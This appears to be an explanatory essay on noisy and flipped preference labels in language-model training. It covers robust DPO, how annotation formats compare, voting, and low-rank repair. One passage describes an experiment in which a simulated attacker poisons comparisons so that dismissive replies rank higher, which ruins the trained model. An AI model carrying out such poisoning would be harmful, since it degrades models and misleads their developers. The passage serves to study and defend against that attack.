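If a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knows the true scores misjudges whether it was flipped with probability $1/(1+e^{|m|})$ at margin $m$. In a dataset of $n$ comparisons with the same margin, they would misjudge about $n\,e^{-|m|}$ labels on average. To bring this number close to zero, $|m|$ has to exceed $\log n$.

Luo and colleagues prove that if every margin is at least $(1+\epsilon)\log n$ for some fixed $\epsilon>0$, the best possible test identifies every flip with probability approaching 1 as the dataset grows. They also prove that if some fixed share of the comparisons have margins below a constant, the probability that any method identifies every flip approaches 0. Both results assume one annotation per comparison.

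For the 19,852 comparisons in the experiment, $\log n$ is 9.9. At that margin, an annotator who makes no recording errors picks the worse response about once in 20,000 comparisons, and few real preferences are that one-sided. If every pair had a margin of 3, as A and D do, even someone who knew the true scores would misjudge about 940 of the 19,852 labels.

The theorem limits how well a developer can clean a dataset, but not how well a model can learn from it. Collecting more comparisons makes flipped labels harder to identify, because each new label may also be flipped. The scores, however, become more accurate with more data, and robust DPO can recover them without identifying the flipped labels.

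Luo and colleagues also prove that, when a constant share of labels is wrong, RW-DPO finds the right direction for the parameters, though not necessarily their size, and identifies every flipped label above a certain margin. The proof assumes linear scores and a first DPO fit that already points in roughly the right direction. It doesn't cover the settings they used for language models.

### Random flips and real errors

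Most of these experiments flip labels at random, which is the easiest case for a method that relies on the model's predictions to identify wrong labels. Random flips have no pattern, so a model trained on mostly correct labels tends to disagree with them. Systematic errors do have a pattern, and the model can learn it. Suppose annotators pick the longer response in 70% of the pairs where it is worse. A model that fits these labels also prefers the longer response in those pairs, so it disagrees with the 30% of labels that are correct. Dr. DPO and ROPO would discount those correct labels, and PLC-DPO and RW-DPO might also reverse some of them.

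Luo and colleagues acknowledge that flips tied to a feature of the responses can spoil the first fit their method depends on. In their simulations of such flips, RW-DPO lowered the error in direction only from 0.591 to 0.566, while training on correct labels gave an error of 0.153. *When Human Preferences Flip* is right that errors in practice depend on the content, but its method works well only if the developer has chosen features that predict those errors.

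Cho and colleagues discuss a related danger, that a model will reinforce its early mistakes once it starts correcting its own labels. One safeguard is to train two reward models side by side and have each select the comparisons that the other trains on. One model may still reject a flipped label that the other has memorized. But if both have learned the same annotators' bias toward long answers, they will accept the same wrong labels. A small set of carefully checked comparisons would be better protection, because it provides evidence independent of the suspect labels.

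These methods can also do little about errors on near-ties, where the margins are too small to distinguish a flipped label from an honest choice, but such errors cause little harm on average.

### Formats other than pairs

The correction for a known error rate extends easily to best-of-N choices. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of picks are wrong and are spread evenly over the other responses. Smoothing multiplies the influence of a wrong pick by $1-\varepsilon N/(N-1)$, and the unbiased correction divides it by the same number. For four responses and $\varepsilon=0.2$, the factors are 0.73 and 1.36, milder than the 0.6 and 1.67 for pairs. In practice, wrong picks fall mostly on the strongest of the other responses, so a developer would have to estimate a separate error rate for each position.

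Rankings cause more trouble if developers split them into pairs first. Suppose annotators rank four responses and mistakenly put the worst one, D, first in 10% of lists, but make no other errors. The three pairs that contain D then have a flip rate of 10%, and the other three have none. A developer who measures the average flip rate of 5% and uses it in robust DPO corrects too little for the pairs with D and too much for the others.

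Splitting a ranking into pairs also exaggerates the evidence against it. In the running example, the order D, A, B, C contradicts the scores on three pairs, with margins of 3, 2 and 1. Treating these pairs as independent makes the correct order $e^6$, or about 400, times as likely as the recorded one. Under Plackett-Luce it is only $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely, because all three contradictions come from one surprising pick, D in first place. A method that estimates reliability should therefore assign one weight to the whole ranking. The robust Plackett-Luce loss works on whole rankings but applies the same correction to all of them, much as label smoothing does for pairs.

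DPO-PRO suits graded comparisons and pairs labeled by several annotators, since both can supply the soft labels it needs. Reliability weights may work best with ratings, because the distance between a rating and the model's prediction can be measured, whereas a comparison can only agree or disagree with the prediction. If careful annotators rarely differ by more than two points, a 10 for a response that deserves a 1 is almost certainly a slip, and it can be detected without a second annotation.

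## Comparing the formats at equal annotation effort

A wrong ranking can do more damage than a flipped comparison even when rankings are the better format overall, because people may rank quickly and seldom make that mistake. Error influence measures only the damage per mistake. Suppose a mistake occurs in a share $q$ of annotations, and one such mistake among $n$ annotations shifts a fitted margin by $b/n$. If annotators have $T$ hours and each annotation takes $t$ hours, then $n = T/t$ and the expected squared error of the margin is roughly

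$$(qb)^2 + \frac{v\,t}{T},$$

where $v/n$ is the variance that remains when nobody makes a mistake. More hours shrink the second term but not the first, since extra annotations contain mistakes in the same proportion. A fast format has a small $t$ and an informative one has a small $v$. The formula also assumes that annotations vary independently. If annotators influence one another, or one person supplies many of the labels, $n$ annotations are worth fewer than $n$.

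### The running example in one table

The table uses $b$ and $v$ from the running example and measures effort by the number of responses read. Annotators have time for 1,200 readings in each format. A rating takes one reading, a comparison takes two, and a ranking or best-of-4 choice takes four. Ratings cover all four responses equally often, and comparisons cover all six pairs equally often. In each row, one annotator makes the worst possible mistake about D.

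| Format and loss | Annotations | Error influence on D | Shift in A's lead over D | Standard error without mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparisons, Bradley-Terry | 600 | −1 | −0.053 | 0.23 |
| Graded comparisons, multiplied loss | 600 | −3 | −0.089 | 0.25 |
| Rankings, split into pairs | 300 | −3 | −0.035 | 0.16 |
| Rankings, Plackett-Luce | 300 | −1.36 | −0.024 | 0.15 |
| Best-of-4 choices | 300 | −1 | −0.109 | 0.33 |
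| Ratings, squared error | 1,200 | −9 | −0.030 | 0.08 |

(The influences are for summed losses at the true scores, each in its own units. The last two columns are first-order estimates in units of score, with a free score for each response. Graded comparisons have weights of 1, 2 and 3 for true gaps of one, two and three points. Careful ratings have a standard deviation of one point.)

The wrong rating has by far the largest error influence but one of the smallest effects on the fitted lead. A wrong best-of-4 choice has the same error influence as a flipped comparison but twice the effect on the fitted lead.

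Rankings look good here mainly because of how the table counts effort. If ranking four responses took as long as making six comparisons, the same effort would produce only 100 rankings, with a standard error of 0.26 under Plackett-Luce, slightly worse than the 0.23 for comparisons. The two formats would be equally precise if a ranking took about as long as four and a half comparisons. The ratings row depends just as heavily on the assumed scatter of one point. If careful ratings varied by three points, their standard error would be 0.24.

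### Comparing against scoring

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, measured both error and time. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Chance decided whether a worker typed in a number for each item or saw the items in pairs and picked the one with the larger number. The researchers then turned the typed numbers into comparisons, counting a tie as half an error:

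| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
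| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was more accurate and faster in every task. (The times are medians for a whole task, not for one judgment.) But the two tasks most like judging AI responses, taglines and search results, had some of the smallest gaps in accuracy and the smallest savings in time. They also have no correct answers, so their "error" is the rate at which workers disagreed.

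These results show that ratings can be less informative than comparisons, even though any two scores can be turned into a comparison. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) explains that scores would necessarily contain at least as much information only if both kinds of judgment had the same random errors. The errors can differ because people can see that one circle is larger than another without first estimating both areas.

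A comparison still conveys only one bit, so lower error per judgment doesn't guarantee a better final estimate. Shah and colleagues tested this on three tasks by repeatedly drawing five workers from each group and fitting a score to every item. Comparisons gave the better order each time. Kendall's $\tau$ with the true order was 0.55 against 0.09 for city distances, 0.51 against 0.30 for piano notes and 0.28 against 0.13 for spelling mistakes. The advantage was less consistent for the sizes of the fitted scores. After rescaling, comparisons halved the squared error for distances (0.17 against 0.33), but the errors were about equal for spelling (0.36 against 0.35), where comparing had reduced the error rate only slightly.

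Their theory explains why neither format always wins. With $d$ items and $n$ judgments, the best achievable squared error per item is $d\sigma_c^2/n$ for scores, where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the scoring noise. For comparisons with noise $\sigma_o$, it lies between

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\sigma_o^2}{n},$$

where $\kappa$, at most 0.25, gets smaller when the items differ greatly relative to the noise. Both formats improve at the same rate as judgments accumulate, so the better one depends on the noise and not on the size of the dataset. The formula can't tell a developer where the switch occurs, because the upper bound is at least 400,000 times the lower one. Shah and colleagues' practical advice is more useful: try both formats on a few items with known answers before choosing.

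Later studies find a smaller advantage in time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions fitted images. Ratings took 10.2 seconds on average and comparisons about 9.5, a difference that was not significant. Most of the difference came from one slow rater, without whom ratings averaged 9.0 seconds and comparisons between different images 8.9. The researchers still consider their hypothesis that comparisons are faster to be supported, partly because an earlier study of paintings found that a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison 10.

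Raters agreed on 95% of the comparisons between captions of different images, but most of those choices were obvious because the captions differed by an average of 2.6 points on a five-point scale. They agreed on 90% of the comparisons between two captions of the same image, where the average gap was 1.2 points. Neither figure is directly comparable to the correlation of 0.65 between raters' scores, because the formats used different items.

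*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found a modest advantage for comparisons in judgments of visual appeal. The rank correlation between one annotator and the group consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 with comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 with ratings. Annotators used the rating scale very differently. One person put 10% of their scores at either end of the scale, while another put 81% there.

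Higher agreement also doesn't show which format is closer to what a developer wants, because people can agree on the wrong criterion. Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons of the same responses often produced different winners.

### Asking for more after one reading

Annotators seem to spend most of their time on long responses reading and thinking. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), they took 419 seconds to choose between two long answers and 455 seconds, only 9% longer, when they also marked specific passages. Each passage an annotator disliked produced an additional training pair, for an average of 10.4 pairs per item instead of one, which the paper describes as more than nine times faster per pair. However, all the pairs from an item depend on one person's reading of two answers, so a single misunderstanding can spoil several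 of them.

Best-worst scaling also asks for more than one choice per reading. The annotator sees several items, usually four, and names the best and the worst. If A is the best of four and D the worst, that settles five of the six pairwise comparisons, all but B against C. Unlike a best-of-4 choice, this format gives direct evidence about the bottom of the list, which reduces the penalty for winner-only feedback. It also doesn't ask for the order of the middle items, where near-tie errors are likely. But a careless annotator who confuses "best" with "worst" reverses all five comparisons.

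Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had crowdworkers judge how positive or negative 3,207 English words and phrases were, using both best-worst scaling and a nine-point rating scale. They split the annotations for each format into random halves, computed scores from each half and correlated the two sets. With ten annotations per term in each half, the correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three annotations per term. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

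Workers who rated the same term twice changed their score 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad matched the number of annotations, but a best-worst annotation takes more effort than a rating because it requires reading four terms and making two picks. Three best-worst annotations per term were as reliable as ten ratings, which means twelve readings and six picks compared with ten readings and ten scores. Reading a word takes almost no time, so best-worst scaling probably did save effort in this study. With the same counts, ratings might take slightly less effort for answers several paragraphs long.

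Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, also recorded how long the sessions took. About 100 people ranked ten life values, such as achievement and tradition, twice in one session. Another 100 completed a best-worst survey of the same values twice, choosing from 11 sets of five or six. When the wording stayed the same, Kendall's $\tau$ between a person's two orders was 0.55 for ranking and 0.82 for best-worst scaling. The ranking sessions took 4.6 minutes and the best-worst sessions took 8.6.

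If repeated rankings had independent, roughly normal errors, collecting 1.9 times as many to match the time would raise $\tau$ from 0.55 to about 0.65. Extra time accounts for some of the advantage over ranking, but probably not all of it. Both sessions included instructions, so the difference in judging time alone is likely larger. The middle of the ranking was the least stable. The value in sixth place changed for 81% of people, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last.

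Best-worst scaling does not always have an advantage over ratings. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) compared the two formats on summaries from two news datasets. The split-half reliability of scores for whole summarization systems was 0.88 with best-worst scaling and 0.46 with ratings on one dataset, but 0.90 and 0.93 on the other. In *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019), ratings on a continuous scale were more consistent than either best-worst scaling or ratings with a few fixed levels. A finer scale may remove some of the weaknesses of ordinary ratings.

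Comparisons of annotation effort can also exaggerate the benefit of best-worst scaling. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* compares 50 best-worst trials for 50 items with 1,225 paired comparisons, but that many are needed only to compare every item with every other. Shah and colleagues show that, for a fixed total number of comparisons, error grows with the number of items at the same rate whether each item is compared with all the others or with a few well-spread ones. A bad design splits the items into two groups and connects them by a single pair, since a mistake on that pair misplaces one whole group relative to the other.

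*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compared agents trained with equal annotation time. Ten experts gave feedback for 21 minutes by comparing pairs of behaviors and for another 21 minutes by comparing groups of behaviors in an interactive display. Groupwise feedback produced the better agent in seven of ten cases. If the two formats were equally good, groupwise feedback would do at least this well by chance about 17% of the time. Practice may also have improved the groupwise results, since everyone used the pairwise tool first.

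### Three labels on one pair or one label on three pairs

Extra effort can also go into repetition. If three people label the same pair and each is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3\varepsilon^2(1-\varepsilon) + \varepsilon^3.$$

If each label is independently flipped 20% of the time, the majority of three labels is wrong 10.4% of the time. Repetition therefore roughly halves the error rate but requires two more comparisons per pair. Asking for the third label only when the first two disagree gives the same error rate with an average of 2.32 comparisons per pair.

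Whether this is worthwhile depends on what else the annotators could have done. By the earlier rule, $N$ comparisons with flip rate $\varepsilon$ carry about as much information as $N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ clean ones. With 300 labels and a 20% flip rate:

| Use of 300 labels | Pairs | Flip rate after voting | Worth in clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 300 | 20% | 108 |
| Two labels, a third if they disagree | 129 | 10.4% | 81 |
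| Three labels, majority vote | 100 | 10.4% | 63 |
| Three labels, keep only unanimous pairs | 52 | 1.5% | 49 |

When labels are flipped at random, labeling new pairs helps training more than relabeling the same ones. This calculation assumes that new prompts and responses are cheap and that the network doesn't memorize individual flips. Repeated labeling makes more sense for a test set, where a wrong label distorts every later measurement, or for a small sample used to measure the flip rate. A developer who already has three votes per pair can also keep the split as a soft label, since a 2–1 vote records disagreement that the majority label discards.

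Majority voting can't remove errors that all annotators share. Suppose half of the 20% error rate comes from pairs where every annotator makes the same mistake, such as preferring a confident but false answer. Then all annotators are wrong on 10% of pairs, and each errs independently on 11% of the rest. Taking the majority of three votes reduces the error rate only to 13.1%, and no number of votes can bring it below 10%.

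Shared errors also make unanimity misleading. Only 1.5% of unanimous verdicts are wrong when errors are independent, but 13.8% are wrong with the shared errors. That is higher than the error rate for all majority labels, because the pairs that every annotator gets wrong always produce a unanimous verdict. A different source of evidence, such as an expert who checks the facts, would help more than another vote.

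### Checking comparisons against one another

Overlapping comparisons can also reveal errors without a second label on the same pair. A flip can create a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but most flips don't. If the true order is always clear and each of the three labels flips with probability 20%, 49% of triples contain at least one flip, but only 16% contain a cycle. In the remaining triples with flips, the labels give a different but consistent order. Cycles can also arise without recording errors, because the Bradley-Terry model gives the lower-scored response some chance of being preferred.

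*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) extends this idea to a whole table of win rates. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of the odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ is $s_i - s_j$. A table of these differences has rank 2, so every row is a combination of the same two rows. Corrupting a few entries breaks this pattern. The method uses robust principal component analysis to split the table into a rank-2 part and a sparse part containing the suspected corruptions, then ranks the responses by the repaired win rates. A second version first fills in missing entries.

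The guarantee that this works rests on demanding assumptions:

- All comparisons follow one underlying set of preferences, with a low-rank pattern such as Bradley-Terry. Two groups with different tastes can break the pattern even if nobody errs.
- Corruption is sparse. For a Bradley-Terry model, the number of corrupted pairs involving any one response must be at most $n/(1024\mu^2)$, where $n$ is the number of responses and $\mu \ge 1$ measures how unevenly the pattern is spread over them. Even one corrupted pair per response therefore requires at least 1,024 responses.
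- Many independent judgments are available for each pair, so that the win rates are accurate. With 1,024 responses, the theorem requires billions of judgments per pair.

The method worked in experiments far outside these conditions. Nguyen and colleagues used 15 responses to a single prompt, which give 105 pairs, and treated GPT-4 Turbo's scores as the truth. With every pair present and 10% corrupted, the method recovered the original table exactly. After they added 15 artificial responses that were assumed to lose to all the real ones, it recovered the table exactly even with 40% corrupted. However, the experiment corrupted exact probabilities, whereas annotators provide wins and losses, and a win rate estimated from three votes can be far off even without corruption.

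They also tested the effect on DPO, using responses from 34 models to 80 prompts. A simulated attacker added five dismissive replies to each prompt, such as a refusal to spend time on the question, and manipulated the comparisons so that these replies ranked higher. The model trained on these data had a length-controlled win rate of 0% on AlpacaEval 2, and its answers were a tenth of their previous length. Training on the repaired data gave a win rate of 10.8%, compared with 8.2% for the original data. Repair shouldn't make data better than the original, so the difference may reflect variation between training runs.

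This attack was well suited to the method because it disrupted the low-rank pattern, which ordinary errors may not do. A 10% flip rate on every pair changes nearly every win rate, so the corruption isn't sparse. A bias that all annotators share can be completely undetectable. If they all give long answers the same bonus, the log-odds become differences between biased scores, and the table still has rank 2. Typical preference data also have only one comparison per prompt, so there are no others to check it against.

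### Six kinds of feedback under the same simulated noise

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, come closest to a direct test of how formats respond to noise. They trained reward models on six types of simulated feedback about agents that control virtual robots and cars:

- Ratings from 1 to 10.
- Pairwise comparisons.
- Demonstrations of good behavior by an expert agent.
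- Corrections, which pair a flawed attempt with a better one.
- Descriptions, which assign a value to a group of similar situations and actions.
- Comparisons between two such groups.

Each dataset contained 10,000 behavior segments of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups for the descriptive feedback types. The true reward was known, so the researchers could measure how closely each learned reward agreed with it. They trained agents on the learned rewards in ten environments, with five datasets per feedback type in the main experiments.

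To put noise on a common scale, they disturbed the underlying rewards instead of choosing an error rate for each format. A noise level $\beta$ adds a random error with a nominal standard deviation of $\beta$ times the range of rewards, cut off at the ends of the range. Ratings shift accordingly, and a comparison flips if the disturbed rewards have the opposite order. (Demonstrations have no reward label, so the noise changes their recorded situations and actions.)

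In the robot locomotion tasks, ratings and comparisons lost more agreement with the true reward than descriptive feedback did. Demonstrations started with low agreement and changed less. Descriptions may benefit from averaging, because each one summarizes a group of similar situations.

But agreement with the true reward predicted the final agent's performance poorly. Humanoid agents came close to expert performance even when their learned rewards agreed relatively little with the true one, while Ant agents were mediocre even when agreement was high. Moderate noise sometimes improved performance, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise acts like label smoothing and shifts emphasis to pairs with a clear difference. At least in these tasks, a format's loss of reward accuracy is therefore not a reliable measure of the harm to the agent.

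The common noise scale doesn't give every format the same amount of human error. Metz and colleagues estimate that the cut-off reduces the noise to about a quarter of its nominal strength. At $\beta = 0.5$, a rating then moves by roughly 1.25 points. Noise of this size on both sides of a comparison flips about 39% of pairs half a point apart and 13% of pairs two points apart. Real annotators might be much better at comparing than at rating, as Shah and colleagues found, or might misclick on easy pairs, which this noise almost never reverses.

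Equal dataset sizes don't mean equal effort either. Watching two clips takes longer than watching one, and people may struggle to put a value on an abstract group of situations. The simulated annotators had no such difficulty, and none of the tasks involved language. The experiment therefore doesn't show which format would best withstand errors in a language model's training data. To find out, researchers would need to measure the noise in labels from people who spend the same time on each format.
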